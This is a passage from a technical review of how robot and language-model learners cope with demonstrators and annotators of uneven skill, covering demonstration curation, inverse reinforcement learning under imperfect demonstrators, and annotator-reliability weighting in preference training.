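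CUPID also improved success at tying a rope, and raised success from 44% to 84% at taking a book from a shelf. In the book task, the original policy had wrongly learned to choose its movement by the background colour. These gains are large, even allowing for only 25 trials per policy. However, in the box and book tasks CUPID corrected a badly balanced set of strategies or scenes, so neither result is evidence about weighting operators by skill.

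*Quality over Quantity* (Lee, Min and colleagues, 2026) measures influence using a few trusted demonstrations, so the robot doesn't have to attempt the task. For each recorded action, the method, QoQ, calculates the direction in which learning from that action would change the policy. It compares this with the direction for every trusted action and scores the recorded action by its closest match. A demonstration's score is the average of its actions' scores. Choosing whole demonstrations worked better than choosing single actions, which produced too many examples of grasping and too few of reaching.

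On a version of Can with 100 successful and 100 failed demonstrations, a policy trained on QoQ's selection succeeded 99.2% of the time, compared with 76.0% for the best rival method. On a real robot grasping a banana, where 40 of the 100 demonstrations had failed, the figures were 86.7% and 56.7%. These conditions suit selection very well because there were many failures, the trusted examples were all successes, and the researchers kept exactly as many demonstrations as they knew to be successful. Anyone who could check which demonstrations had succeeded could remove the failures without an influence function.

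Xu and colleagues' 300 demonstrations had all succeeded, so there was less to gain from selecting among them. Their own implementation of CUPID gave 77.2% on Square with half the data and 82.0% with three quarters, neither significantly better than random selection. Scoring the demonstrations took about 36 hours on a graphics processor, while scoring them by length took almost no time. CUPID's rankings were also unstable, correlating at only 0.16 to 0.31 across three repetitions. Noisy estimates cause the same problem here as in the forecast combination puzzle.

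### Mistakes that the scores miss

Researchers can check a score by planting mistakes in good demonstrations. Bedi (2026), in *Auditing Demonstration Curation Metrics*, did this with seven scores and a simple simulated robot that carries an object to a goal. In one test, 40% of the demonstrations had minor defects such as shaky movement or an early end. In the other, 40% had the gripper open too soon and drop the object. The table shows, for six of the scores, the chance of ranking a good demonstration above a defective one. Guessing gives 0.5, and anything lower means that the score tends to prefer the defective demonstration:

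| Score | What it favours | Minor defects | Dropped object |
|---|---|---|---|
| Isolation forest | Actions that are not unusual | 0.97 | 0.54 |
| Nearest neighbours | Paths and actions close to those of similar demonstrations | 0.87 | 0.86 |
| Trajectory alignment | Paths close to the group's typical path | 0.53 | 0.76 |
| Length | Typical duration | 0.63 | 0.50 |
| Smoothness | Smooth movement | 0.48 | 0.24 |
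| Entropy | Varied actions | 0.00 | 0.47 |

Only the two scores based on both where the arm went and how it moved detected the drops. Using the isolation forest to remove demonstrations with minor defects raised success from 55% to 71%, about as high as training on good demonstrations alone. For drops, selecting with the best score raised success from 36% to 48%, compared with 63% for good demonstrations alone. Selecting by smoothness gave 27%, but with three training runs, the apparent decrease could be due to chance. Every policy in these comparisons learned from 150 demonstrations, so the amount of data does not explain the differences.

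Duration can also inflate a score. *What Demonstration Curation Metrics Do to Your Policy* (Bedi, 2026) reports that, in a more realistic simulation, the isolation forest detected drops perfectly, scoring 1.00. However, the defective recordings all ran to the 500-step limit, while good ones ended after about 325 steps. When Bedi cut every recording to 324 steps, the score fell to 0.44.

The same study found that the best detector of drops, which scored 0.80, led to a policy that succeeded 13% of the time, while a weaker detector, which scored 0.64, led to one that succeeded 90% of the time. This supports judging a score by the trained policy, but the figures are hard to interpret. Only 16 of the 80 demonstrations were good and every selection kept 60, so at least 44 showed the robot dropping the bowl, even in the selection that led to 90%. Results also varied widely between training runs.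 In a follow-up, *Phase-Localized Curation Does Not Help* (Bedi, 2026), five runs with the same selection method on the same task produced policies that succeeded 90%, 3%, 0%, 97% and 100% of the time.

### What weaker operators contribute

Selecting the better demonstrations can make the trained policy worse, even when the demonstrators' skill is known. When Agia and colleagues used robomimic's own quality labels to discard lower-quality demonstrations, success fell on two of three tasks. On Square, removing almost any demonstrations reduced success. On the easiest task, lifting a cube, about 15% of the data was enough. Selection helped most on a difficult task that required two arms to work together precisely.

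Weaker operators add to the amount of training data. On Square, using all 300 demonstrations instead of a random 75 added 17 points, even though the additional data had the same mix of skill. A selected subset therefore has to make up for what it loses by being smaller.

Recordings from less skilled demonstrators may include situations that experts avoid, such as a dropped nut. Selecting for short demonstrations can remove these situations from the training data, because a recording that includes a mistake and a recovery is longer.

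Hu, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *RaC*, show how valuable recovery can be. When a robot is about to fail, a person takes control, moves it back to a familiar position and then completes the step. Moving back undoes progress, so a score based on efficiency would penalize it. It also lets the robot try again. If each attempt works 60% of the time and the robot can always reset, it succeeds within three attempts with probability

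1 − 0.4³ = 0.936.

On three real tasks, including hanging a shirt, policies trained this way beat the previous best methods using a tenth of the data. The people in this study recovered deliberately, and a novice's accidental recoveries may be less useful. They may also be rare, since Hu and colleagues found recovery in only 3.68% of the episodes in DROID, a large public collection of robot demonstrations.

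*Using Non-Expert Data to Robustify Imitation Learning via Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2025) proposes a learner that joins part of a non-expert's recorded path to an expert's, so that the robot can return from an unfamiliar situation to one the expert knew how to handle.

Selecting demonstrations for variety alone does not reliably give useful coverage. One of Xu and colleagues' scores ranked demonstrations by how much removing each one would reduce the variety of hand paths. When they kept the top quarter of the Square data by this score, success fell to 41.7%, compared with 59.8% to 62.5% for three random quarters. On Can it fell to 74.0%, compared with 94.7% for a random quarter. The most unusual paths were often the clumsiest. Of the 75 selected Square demonstrations, 51 came from the least skilled operators and two from the most skilled. Skill was not the only cause, because two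 other diversity-based selections had identical mixtures of skill but succeeded 47.0% and 58.0% of the time.

Selection helps more in large, varied collections. In *ATHENA* (2026), filtering a clean set of 150 demonstrations made little difference, but keeping half of a mixed set of 1,650 raised average success from 36.3% to 48.3% in tidy scenes and from 37.0% to 42.3% in varied ones. The larger set mixed different scenes, so this gain too may reflect the demonstrations' relevance more than the demonstrators' skill.

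A developer can also use different data at different stages of training. Training for *π0* (2024), a general-purpose robot model, starts with diverse, lower-quality data, which its developers expect to teach recovery from mistakes, and ends with carefully chosen data that teaches fluent performance.

Another option is to keep every recording and tell the learner how good each one is. *π0.7* (2026) describes a later model that receives each recording's speed, a quality score from 1 to 5 and labels for mistakes. At run time, the user asks for fast, high-quality behaviour without mistakes. The model can then learn about unusual situations from the weaker recordings without taking their quality as its target.

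*What Matters in Quality-Aware VLA Pretraining* (2026) compared quality labels with weighting and filtering, using 5,000 human demonstrations of naturally uneven quality and 24 target tasks. On average across three robot models, labelling whole recordings for quality during initial training led to higher success after further training on the target task than plain cloning did.

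## Inferring a reward from imperfect demonstrators

Selecting recordings changes which behaviour a learner copies. Inverse reinforcement learning instead estimates the reward the demonstrators were pursuing, and a policy trained on that reward could do better than any of them. For example, several drivers who each take some bends badly may all be trying to take them well.

Researchers have developed two main ways to infer a reward when no demonstrator acts perfectly. Likelihood methods give each demonstrator a rationality parameter β and find the reward function that makes the recorded actions most probable. Feasible-set methods set a limit on how far each demonstrator can fall short of the best behaviour and keep every reward function consistent with all the limits.

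### How β changes the evidence

Suppose a situation offers three actions, a, b and c, with true rewards 1, 0 and 0, written (1, 0, 0). The learner compares this reward function with a wrong one, (0, 1, 0). Under the Boltzmann rule, each choice of a multiplies the odds on the true function by e^β, and each choice of b divides them by e^β. Choosing c leaves the odds unchanged because it is equally likely under both functions.

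If a demonstrator picks a eight times and b twice, the odds on the true function rise by a factor of e^(6β), which is about 20 if the learner assumes β = 0.5 and about 160,000 if it assumes β = 2. A low β also reduces the effect of misleading evidence. After a single choice of b, the learner favours the wrong function by 1.6 to 1 with β = 0.5, and by 7.4 to 1 with β = 2.

Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning applies this calculation to many candidate reward functions and assigns each a probability. Maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning finds the single most likely function, usually a weighted sum of measurable features such as speed and distance from the kerb. On a task with several steps, the value of an action includes the later rewards it is likely to bring, so the learner also has to know or discover what each action leads to.

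Maximum-entropy methods fit a policy whose average features match those of the demonstrations. Beliaev and Pedarsani (2024) show in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning by Estimating Expertise of Demonstrators* that if a learner treats all demonstrators as the same expert, and each supplies the same number of recordings, this policy earns exactly the demonstrators' average reward. A learner can do better by always taking the best action under the inferred reward, but as with cloning, this corrects random slips but not shared habits.

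### Estimating β and bias together

Beliaev and Pedarsani's method, IRLEED, models two kinds of error in each demonstrator. A low reliability, βᵢ, means that person i chooses erratically, and a bias, εᵢ, means that they pursue a slightly wrong reward, for example by overvaluing speed when driving. If θ is the list of true feature weights, person i acts as though the weights were θ + εᵢ.

IRLEED estimates θ and everyone's β and bias together. It adjusts the shared weights in the direction

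sum over people of βᵢ × (person i's average features − the average features that the model predicts for i),

so β acts as each person's weight. It lowers a person's β when the model's version of that person earns more, by the person's own supposed reward, than the real person did.

The records do not determine how much of a person's behaviour is bias, because the model fits them equally well if θ is zero and each person's bias contains a complete reward function. IRLEED penalizes large biases to prevent this, which amounts to assuming that the true reward lies near the middle of what the demonstrators seem to want. If most of them have the same bias, the penalty favours making it part of the shared reward. Beliaev and Pedarsani prove that the true reward is among the best-fitting solutions, but not that IRLEED will find it.

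In small grid worlds with five simulated demonstrators, IRLEED's policies did 30.3% better on average than those from ordinary maximum-entropy learning. The researchers drew the biases at random around zero, so they tended to cancel, which suits the method. The next table comes from a simulated moon landing with three demonstrators. It gives the learned policy's reward as a multiple of the best demonstrator's. IQ is the method on which the researchers built IRLEED, and it makes no allowance for skill:

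| Demonstrators' errors | IQ | ILEED | IRLEED |
|---|---|---|---|
| Erratic choices and biased rewards | 0.81 | 0.84 | 1.34 |
| Erratic choices only | 1.05 | 1.06 | 1.18 |
| Biased rewards only | 0.99 | 0.85 | 1.14 |
| Neither | 0.99 | 1.01 | 0.98 |

IRLEED's advantage disappeared when the demonstrators made no errors, which suggests that IRLEED corrects for errors. ILEED, by contrast, kept its advantage on the hardest grid worlds even when the demonstrators made no errors.

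The tests with human data provide weaker evidence about skill. Adding recordings of adept human players to those of a simulated expert raised IRLEED's score from 768 to 910 on the video game Space Invaders and from 8,049 to 9,336 on Qbert, while IQ's scores hardly changed. But the human recordings came from screenshots with different colours and timing, so IRLEED may have been correcting for the recording method rather than the players' mistakes.

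One β per person may also be too crude. Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026), in *Robots That Know What to Ask*, give each person a separate β for each feature. Someone who shows a robot how to carry coffee may keep the cup upright but pay no attention to how close it passes to a laptop. The β for distance from the laptop is then near zero, and the demonstrations carry no information about how much that distance matters. The robot can't tell whether the person overlooked a feature or doesn't care about it, so it looks for features that vary widely between demonstrations and asks the person to demonstrate again with those in mind.

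### Why likelihood favours common behaviour

Under the Boltzmann rule, better actions are more common, so a likelihood method tends to infer that common actions are good. But bad actions can also be common if demonstrators share a bad habit. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2026) proves that a likelihood method can then choose a badly wrong reward function, even if one demonstrator is almost perfect.

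The proof uses one situation with two actions. Suppose a good demonstrator picks the right action 99% of the time and has β = 5, while each poor demonstrator always picks the wrong one and has β = 1. When the learner rates the actions equally, the good demonstrator's records push it towards the right action with a strength of 5 × (0.99 − 0.01) = 4.9. Each poor demonstrator's records push it the opposite way with a strength of 1, so five of them are enough to make the learner rate the wrong action higher.

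The result depends on the learner giving the poor demonstrators a positive β, since it would ignore them if their β were zero. Estimating β from the same records would not help, for the same reason that ILEED favors the drivers who brake late.

Likelihood methods can fail even when every demonstration is correct. Joshi, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Answer from Correct Demonstrations*, study questions with many acceptable answers, such as proof problems in mathematics. A likelihood method tries to reproduce how often the demonstrator gives each answer, although one good answer would be enough. They prove that this can fail if the learner knows only that the reward function belongs to some limited class. Their alternative does nearly as well as the demonstrator, and the data it needs grow only with the logarithm of the number of candidate functions.

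### Ranking the demonstrations

An earlier approach used rankings to avoid simply rewarding what demonstrators did most often. T-REX, from 2019, takes recordings that someone has ranked and fits a reward function that gives higher totals to the better ones. It treats each pair as a Boltzmann choice, as reward learning from annotators' comparisons does. D-REX, from 2020, generates its own rankings by cloning the demonstrators and adding noise to the cloned policy.

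If the rewards keep rising in the direction the ranking indicates, the learner can aim for behaviour better than any it saw. Kim and colleagues show that this can go wrong too. Suppose one person always picks a, two people pick b 99% of the time and a otherwise, and a fourth always picks c. The true reward is 1 for a and 0 for b and c. If the ranking records only that each of the first three did better than the fourth, T-REX's best fit assigns 1 to b and 0 to a and c, because two of the three comparisons favour b and one favours a.

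The ranking in this example omits the most useful comparisons, which place the person who always picks a above each of the two who prefer b. Adding them would make the best fit (1, 0, 0). But a complete ranking is often unavailable, and people who are equally good at different tasks cannot be ranked against each other.

### Limits on each person's shortfall

A person's shortfall under a reward function r is

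shortfall = best average reward that any policy earns under r − average reward that the person earns under r.

A feasible-set method requires a limit on each person's shortfall and keeps every reward function r under which nobody exceeds their limit. To give the limits a fixed scale, Kim and colleagues consider only reward functions whose values are non-negative and sum to one.

Take the situation with true reward (1, 0, 0) and a demonstrator who picks a 80% of the time and b 20%. The demonstrator earns 0.8 on average, so the true shortfall is 0.2. The table shows which reward functions survive under different limits:

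| Declared limit | (1, 0, 0), the truth: shortfall 0.2 | (0.4, 0.6, 0): shortfall 0.16 | (0.2, 0.8, 0): shortfall 0.48 | (0, 1, 0): shortfall 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Excluded | Excluded | Excluded | Excluded |
| 0.1 | Excluded | Excluded | Excluded | Excluded |
| 0.2 | Kept | Kept | Excluded | Excluded |
| 0.5 | Kept | Kept | Kept | Excluded |
| 1 | Kept | Kept | Kept | Kept |

A limit of 0.1 overstates the person's skill and excludes the true reward function. Raising the limit to 0.5 understates their skill, which keeps the true function but also lets in more wrong ones. A policy can still choose well when the true function is excluded. For example, a limit of 0.1 allows (0.7, 0.3, 0), and a policy trained on that function would always choose a. But a limit of 0, which assumes the person is perfect, allows only functions that rate a and b equally, and a policy trained on one of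 those could choose b every time and earn no true reward.

The learner gets no warning when a limit on a demonstrator's shortfall is too strict, because the feasible set is never empty. A reward function that gives every action the same reward makes every demonstrator's shortfall zero, so it satisfies any limits.

### Weaker demonstrators alongside an expert

In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Sub-optimal Experts*, Poiani, Curti and colleagues (2024) assume that one demonstrator is optimal, that the learner knows which one, and that there is a known limit on how far each of the others falls short of optimal. Their example is a racing team with recordings of professionals, test drivers and trainees.

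An optimal demonstrator who always picks a shows that a is best or tied for best, but not how much worse b is. A weaker demonstrator who sometimes picks b can put an upper limit on that difference. If this person picks b 20% of the time and falls short of the optimal average reward by at most 0.05, then b can be at most 0.05 / 0.2 = 0.25 worse than a. The learner gets little information from rare mistakes. If the person picked b only 1% of the time, the limit would be 5, which is more than the whole range of possible rewards. In longer tasks, the limit depends on how often the weaker demonstrator reaches the situation and takes the action there.

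A weaker demonstrator therefore helps most by behaving very differently from the expert while doing almost as well, and one who copies the expert adds nothing. The method needs more data because the learner also has to estimate the weaker demonstrators' policies. Poiani and colleagues prove that the problem is always at least as hard as learning from the expert alone, and can be much harder if the weaker demonstrators take some actions rarely. Their analysis assumes the learner can ask what each demonstrator would do in any situation, which is not possible with a fixed set of recordings.

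Several optimal demonstrators can reveal even more about the reward if their circumstances differ. *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rolland, Viano and colleagues, 2022) gives conditions under which experts in different environments, or with different degrees of patience, determine the reward function up to an added constant. This result does not apply when the demonstrators differ in skill and none is optimal.

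### Recovering a reward without an expert

Kim and colleagues do without an optimal demonstrator and keep only the limits. Adding a demonstrator never enlarges the set of feasible reward functions, and it shrinks the set if and only if the new demonstrator exceeds their limit under at least one function still in it.

Suppose a second demonstrator, also with a limit of 0.2, picks a 80% of the time and c 20%. Under the reward function (0.4, 0.6, 0), which the first demonstrator's limit allowed, this person earns 0.32 and falls short by 0.28. That exceeds the limit, so the function is excluded, even though the second demonstrator is no more skilled than the first.

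Kim and colleagues also give a simpler test, based on coverage. Let α be the share of time the new person spends on situation-action pairs that nobody has shown before, and let n be the number of pairs already shown. The set is sure to shrink if the new person's limit is below α/n, which here is 0.2/2 = 0.1. The new person's limit is higher than that, yet the set still shrinks, so passing the test isn't necessary.

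Kim and colleagues prove two results about recovering a reward function under which the best policy is optimal. First, if some mixture of the demonstrators behaves almost like the best policy, and the limits on their shortfalls are small, then the best policy is nearly optimal under every reward function that fits those limits. The second result holds even if no demonstrator is close to optimal, provided that every seriously wrong reward function would put at least one demonstrator's shortfall above their limit. A finite number of demonstrators can be enough to rule out all such functions. To guarantee this, they assume that the limits are close to the demonstrators' actual shortfalls under suitable correct functions.

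Coverage and accurate limits are not always enough to rule out a wrong reward function. The two demonstrators above have shown all three actions, and their limits are exactly right. But both fall short by only 0.16 under (0.2, 0.4, 0.4), so the learner cannot rule out this function, even though it gives a the lowest reward.

The learner therefore needs a rule for choosing one function from the set. Kim and colleagues choose the function that most favours the average demonstrator over a baseline policy known to be worse. With random choice as the baseline, applying this rule to the two demonstrators' records gives (1, 0, 0), which is the true function.

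This rule counts all the demonstrators equally, so the preference for common behaviour can return. Kim and colleagues suggest using random choice as the baseline when no natural one exists, but random choice is not always worse than the demonstrators. In the example with one good demonstrator and five poor ones, it earns 0.5, while the six people average 0.165. With a limit of 0.01 on the good demonstrator and 1 on the others, the rule selects a function that rates the wrong action only about 0.01 higher, but a policy that maximized this function would choose the wrong action every time.

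### Portals and arithmetic tools

Kim and colleagues compared their method with maximum-entropy learning in a grid world of 400 squares and 20 portals, each of which moved the traveller to another square. Demonstrators who did not know about a portal took the best route without it. In one test, each new demonstrator knew one more portal than the last, and the twentieth was optimal. In the other, each demonstrator knew a different single portal. The scores show how far the best policy falls short under the learned reward, so lower is better:

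| Demonstrators' knowledge | Feasible set, 1 person | Feasible set, 20 people | Maximum entropy, 1 person | Maximum entropy, 20 people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One more portal each time | 0.428 | 0.002 | 0.594 | 0.330 |
| One different portal each | 0.389 | 0.043 | 0.564 | 0.550 |

The second row supports the claim about coverage, since the feasible-set method learned nearly the right reward from 20 people who each knew one portal. However, a function that gave every action the same reward would score a perfect 0 on this measure, and the reported results do not include the performance of policies trained on the learned rewards.

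The experiment also did not test unequal weights. The researchers gave every demonstrator the same limit (0.1) and the same β (1), even in the test where skill varied widely. The experiment therefore compares two ways of using equally rated demonstrators, and does not show whether IRLEED, which estimates a β for each demonstrator, would have done better than the maximum-entropy baseline.

In a test with a small language model, five artificial demonstrators answered arithmetic questions by calling tools such as "add" and "divide". Each knew one tool and wrote "unknown" in place of the others. After training with the feasible-set method, the model scored a correct answer above one with a single wrong tool name 63.7% of the time with one demonstrator and 75.2% with five. Maximum-entropy learning averaged 32.3%, which is worse than guessing.

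Part of that gap probably comes from Kim and colleagues' baseline answer, which was "unknown" for every tool call. For each call, one demonstrator in five gives the right name and four write "unknown". Subtracting the baseline from the demonstrators' average leaves a weight of 0.2 on the right name and 0.8 − 1 = −0.2 on "unknown". The feasible-set method thus had an example of the mistake to avoid, and the maximum-entropy method had no such example.

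### Overstating and understating skill

Likelihood methods show an asymmetry similar to that in the table of limits. In simulations, Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues (2022), in *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards*, found that overestimating β damages the inferred reward much more than underestimating it. They prove that when a person makes a poor choice, the probability of that choice under the true reward falls exponentially as the assumed β rises. If the person never errs, the true reward remains among the best-fitting rewards whatever β the learner assumes.

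A learner can also overestimate people's skill by assuming that they could have done things they couldn't. *I Know What You Meant* (Jonnavittula and Losey, 2020) gives the example of someone who uses a joystick to control a robot arm and tries to carry coffee upright, but can't avoid spilling most of it. A learner that assumes the person could have made any movement concludes that the person wanted to spill the coffee. Jonnavittula and Losey prove that, in the worst case, a learner that overestimates what a perfectly rational person can do becomes certain of a wrong reward, while one that underestimates it learns nothing.

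Both results concern feedback from one person at a time. When several people disagree, understating one person's skill gives the others more relative influence. Suppose an expert with β = 3 picks a once, and five novices with β = 0.5 each pick b once. The combined evidence favours (1, 0, 0) over (0, 1, 0) by e^(3 − 2.5), or about 1.6 to 1. If the learner assumes the expert's β is 2, the evidence favours the wrong function by the same margin. Halving everyone's β would make the learner less sure but not change which function it favours.

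Loosening the expert's feasible-set limit does not give any other demonstrator's limit more influence, and the true reward function stays in the set as long as every limit is loose enough. Looser limits do harm because they leave the learner a larger set of functions to choose from. If every limit is 1, the set excludes no function, and Kim and colleagues' rule rewards whichever action the demonstrators take most often relative to the baseline.

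### What each method has to know

All these methods need information that the demonstrations do not supply:

| Method | What it needs or assumes | What happens if that is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Likelihood with fixed β | Each person's β | Slips look like preferences, or the wrong people prevail |
| IRLEED | Biases are small and mostly different | A shared bias becomes part of the reward |
| T-REX | A ranking of the recordings | The reward can favour a mediocre person's habit |
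| Poiani and colleagues | Who is optimal, and a limit for everyone else | A mistaken choice of expert can exclude the truth |
| Kim and colleagues | A limit for everyone, and a worse baseline policy | Strict limits can exclude the truth, and loose ones leave the choice to average behaviour |

Most methods for inferring a reward from demonstrations depend on assumptions about how people plan. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) proves that standard models of behaviour are not robust to wrong assumptions about how much a person discounts the future or what their actions lead to. For example, if a driver brakes late because they misjudge the grip of a wet road, a learner that assumes they judged it correctly may infer that they enjoy braking late.

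One way to measure β is to ask people to pursue a reward that the learner already knows, much as risk analysts use calibration questions. Ghosal and colleagues tested this in simulation with five pieces of feedback on each of four known reward functions, and the fitted β worked almost as well as the true one. Fitting β also helped when the simulated people were short-sighted, but not when they were too optimistic about what would happen. In a study with seven people, fitting β improved learning from demonstrations, which the researchers had made difficult to give by making the controls slippery. It made little difference for learning from comparisons, which people answered almost perfectly.

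Tests could also set limits, but a cautious limit has to allow for luck. If each test is worth 1 for success and 0 for failure, a demonstrator who succeeds at 8 of 10 has an estimated shortfall of 0.2, but the true success rate could be as low as 44%, so a safe limit would be 0.56. After 80 successes in 100 tests, the safe limit would be about 0.29. When there are no such tests, Kim and colleagues suggest starting with loose limits and tightening them while performance on validation data holds up, which still requires a trusted way to measure performance.

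## Weighting annotators and choosing whom to ask

Researchers who learn from annotators' comparisons usually model all the annotators as one person with a single β. Freedman and colleagues note that Stiennon and colleagues did this in their 2020 work on training summarizers, as did the InstructGPT and Anthropic projects of 2022. Yet annotators and researchers in these projects disagreed with one another 23% to 37% of the time.

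A model that gives every annotator the same β still predicts some disagreement, so disagreement alone does not show that annotators differ in reliability. If two annotators err independently, they disagree on 37% of questions whether both are right 75.5% of the time or one is right 99% of the time and the other 63%. Unequal weights would help only in the second case, and the learner can detect that case only if each answer is labeled with its annotator.

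### A trust value for each annotator

TriTrust, the method in *Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip*, estimates annotators' reliability and the reward function together. The probability that annotator k prefers i to j is

1 / (1 + exp(−αₖ × (R(i) − R(j)))),

where R is the learned reward and αₖ is the annotator's trust value. This is the Boltzmann rule with α in place of β, except that α can be negative. A negative value means that the annotator tends to prefer the worse option.

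Training adjusts each trust value to make that annotator's answers more probable. If an annotator picks the better of two options with probability p, and the options differ by a reward gap Δ, the average push on the trust value is

Δ × (p − the probability that the model currently gives to that choice).

The table shows the push for a gap of 2, and the trust value at which it stops:

| Annotator | Picks the better option | Push when α = 0 | Push when α = 1 | Final α |
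|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reliable | 90% | +0.80 | +0.04 | 1.10 |
| Random | 50% | 0 | −0.76 | 0 |
| Inverted | 10% | −0.80 | −1.56 | −1.10 |

The inverted annotator ends up as useful as the reliable one. When the reliable annotator picks the better option, the estimated gap rises by 1.10 × 0.1 = 0.11. When the inverted annotator picks the worse option, the negative trust value reverses the answer, so the gap again rises by 0.11. The random annotator's answers have no effect.

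The trust value of an annotator who never erred would grow without limit, so TriTrust keeps trust values between −1 and 1. It also rescales them so that the largest magnitude is always 1, because otherwise they could all stay near zero and slow learning.

These calculations assume that the learned reward already ranks the options correctly. At the start, every option has the same reward and every annotator has the same trust value, so the first updates follow the majority. With three reliable annotators and one inverted one, the reward moves in the right direction and the trust values then separate. With one reliable annotator and three inverted ones, the reward moves in the wrong direction, and TriTrust gives the reliable annotator a negative trust value. This reversed solution fits the answers equally well, so the method needs reliable annotators to outnumber inverted ones. In simulations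 that met this condition, TriTrust found the right direction about 99% of the time.

### Tests with inverted and random annotators

The main experiments used simulated robots and four simulated annotators, each of whom judged different pairs. In one version, three annotators were reliable and the fourth always gave the wrong answer. When the task was for a robot arm to sweep an object into a target area, TriTrust did almost as well as a policy trained on the true reward. PEBBLE, which TriTrust builds on, weights all annotators equally and failed to learn the task. RIME and MCP, which are designed to detect suspect answers instead of suspect annotators, did better than PEBBLE but worse than TriTrust.

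Equal weighting failed even though 75% of the answers were right. Each pair had only one answer, so for a quarter of the pairs the learner had only a wrong one. With enough answers about each pair, the correct majority would prevail. PEBBLE's questions are also about behaviour that the robot produces during training, so an early mistake in the reward can make later questions less useful.

TriTrust's advantage was smaller when the fourth annotator answered at random. RIME did about as well as TriTrust for much of training on the sweeping task, and TriTrust did no better than the other methods on the simulated cheetah running task. A learner can at best ignore random answers, because they contain no useful information. If the fourth annotator inverts the answers instead, flipping them back adds a third to the useful data from the other three.

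In a walking task with five annotators, the amount of feedback needed depended on the mix of reliable, random and inverted annotators. When all or nearly all were reliable, 500 to 1,000 comparisons were enough for good performance. With two reliable annotators and three random ones, performance was moderate at that point and high after 10,000 comparisons. Reliable annotators can therefore be a minority, as long as they outnumber the inverted ones. When inverted annotators dominated, more comparisons did not help. In some mixed groups, performance rose sharply at 5,000 comparisons and fell again at 10,000.

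All these annotators were simulated, and each was perfectly reliable, perfectly random or perfectly wrong. A real annotator might read a rating scale backwards and give inverted answers, but most poor annotators are probably closer to random, and TriTrust's advantage is small for them. TriTrust also gives each annotator a single trust value, which cannot describe someone who judges obvious cases well and close ones badly.

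### Reliability in language-model training

*Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* (Huang, Zong and colleagues, 2026) applies Dawid and Skene's procedure to chatbot training. Each annotator prefers answer A, prefers answer B or calls a tie. The paper's method, RGPO, alternates between estimating the true preferences and each annotator's confusion matrix. To measure an annotator's reliability, it averages how often they recognize a true preference for A, a true preference for B and a true tie.

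RGPO discards the pairs that it judges to be ties and weights the rest by how strongly the reliable annotators agree. It starts with the reliability-weighted share of votes for each answer and calculates

s = 1 − entropy of the two shares,

which is 1 for a unanimous vote and 0 for an even split. The pair's weight in training is then (tanh(s) + 1)/2. If five annotators are equally reliable, a 5–0 vote has a weight of 0.88, a 4–1 vote 0.64 and a 3–2 vote 0.51. Ordinary training on majority labels would treat all three votes alike. RGPO distinguishes them, but a 3–2 vote still counts 58% as much as a unanimous one.

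Huang and colleagues added RGPO to three ways of training a language model directly on preferences, without a separate reward model: DPO, SimPO and IPO. They used two open models, with 8 billion and 7 billion parameters, and two datasets. The table shows how often an automatic judge preferred the trained model's answers to those of a GPT-4 model, after a correction for length. Each cell gives the percentage without RGPO, then with it:

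| Training method | MultiPref, Llama | MultiPref, Qwen | HelpSteer2, Llama | HelpSteer2, Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 35.6, 38.3 | 50.8, 52.0 | 28.8, 31.8 | 44.3, 46.4 |
| SimPO | 60.5, 63.3 | 73.1, 80.1 | 28.6, 40.3 | 31.0, 38.5 |
| IPO | 42.0, 42.9 | 54.6, 55.8 | 38.7, 38.8 | 47.6, 48.2 |

RGPO raised the score in all twelve cases, by an average of 7.2 points with SimPO and 1.5 points with the other two methods. On a harder set of questions, it slightly lowered the score in two of the twelve cases.

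It is less clear whether the gains came from knowing which annotators were reliable. HelpSteer2 does not record who gave each answer, so Huang and colleagues treated all answers in the same list position as one annotator's. They argue that the six positions differ systematically, but each may combine answers from many people. Yet the average gain was larger on HelpSteer2 (4.2 points) than on MultiPref (2.6 points), which does identify its annotators.

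Much of the benefit may instead come from removing ambiguous pairs. RGPO classified 29% of MultiPref pairs and 32% of HelpSteer2 pairs as ties, compared with 12% in each dataset when every vote counted equally. Huang and colleagues tested one alternative explanation by removing the pairs that MultiPref's annotators said they were least confident about. With Llama and DPO, this raised the score from 35.6% to 36.1%, while RGPO raised it to 38.3%. A more direct test would discard as many pairs as RGPO does, choosing those with the closest unweighted votes.

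The reliability estimates are rough. MultiPref's annotators had an average reliability of 0.65, and most scored between 0.5 and 0.8. Most of those who scored below 0.4 had labelled very few pairs, so their scores reflect a lack of data more than a lack of skill. RGPO also assumes that every pair has one true preference, so it treats annotators with unusual values as unreliable.

### Weights for answers, and weights from consistency

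When a dataset does not identify its annotators, a learner can estimate a weight for each answer. *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) supposes that an answer reports the true preference with probability w and its opposite with probability 1 − w. If the learned reward gives a probability of 0.9 to the preference that the annotator reported, the probability of the answer is

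0.9w + 0.1(1 − w).

This is 0.9 when w is 1, 0.5 when w is ½ and 0.1 when w is 0.

With a separate weight w for every answer, the learner could explain any set of answers with almost any reward function, by setting w to 1 for answers that agree with the function and to 0 for the rest. The method therefore penalizes low weights and assumes that most comparisons are reliable. TriTrust instead assumes that most annotators are reliable. This can be true even when most answers are wrong, for example if one inverted annotator supplies 60% of the answers and four reliable annotators supply the rest.

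*RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* proposes scoring annotators by their consistency. An analyst would ask the same question again later, reword it or swap the order of the two answers, and then give less weight to people whose choices changed. The analyst could average each person's scores or use the lowest. Someone who scored 0.9 on three checks and 0.3 on a fourth would get 0.75 with the average and 0.3 with the lowest score. This method doesn't need a reliable majority, because it compares people only with themselves. However, it cannot detect consistent mistakes, so an annotator who always chose the worse answer would get a perfect score.

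Reliability can also depend on the question. An annotator may recognize a clear explanation but be unable to check whether it is true. For each comparison, *Scalable Oversight by Accounting for Unreliable Feedback* adjusts the choice rule for how well the annotator's answer is likely to match their real preference. In a setting designed to produce unreliable answers, the preferences learned this way gave more weight to qualities such as factual accuracy than those learned by existing methods.

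### Why a less reliable annotator can teach more

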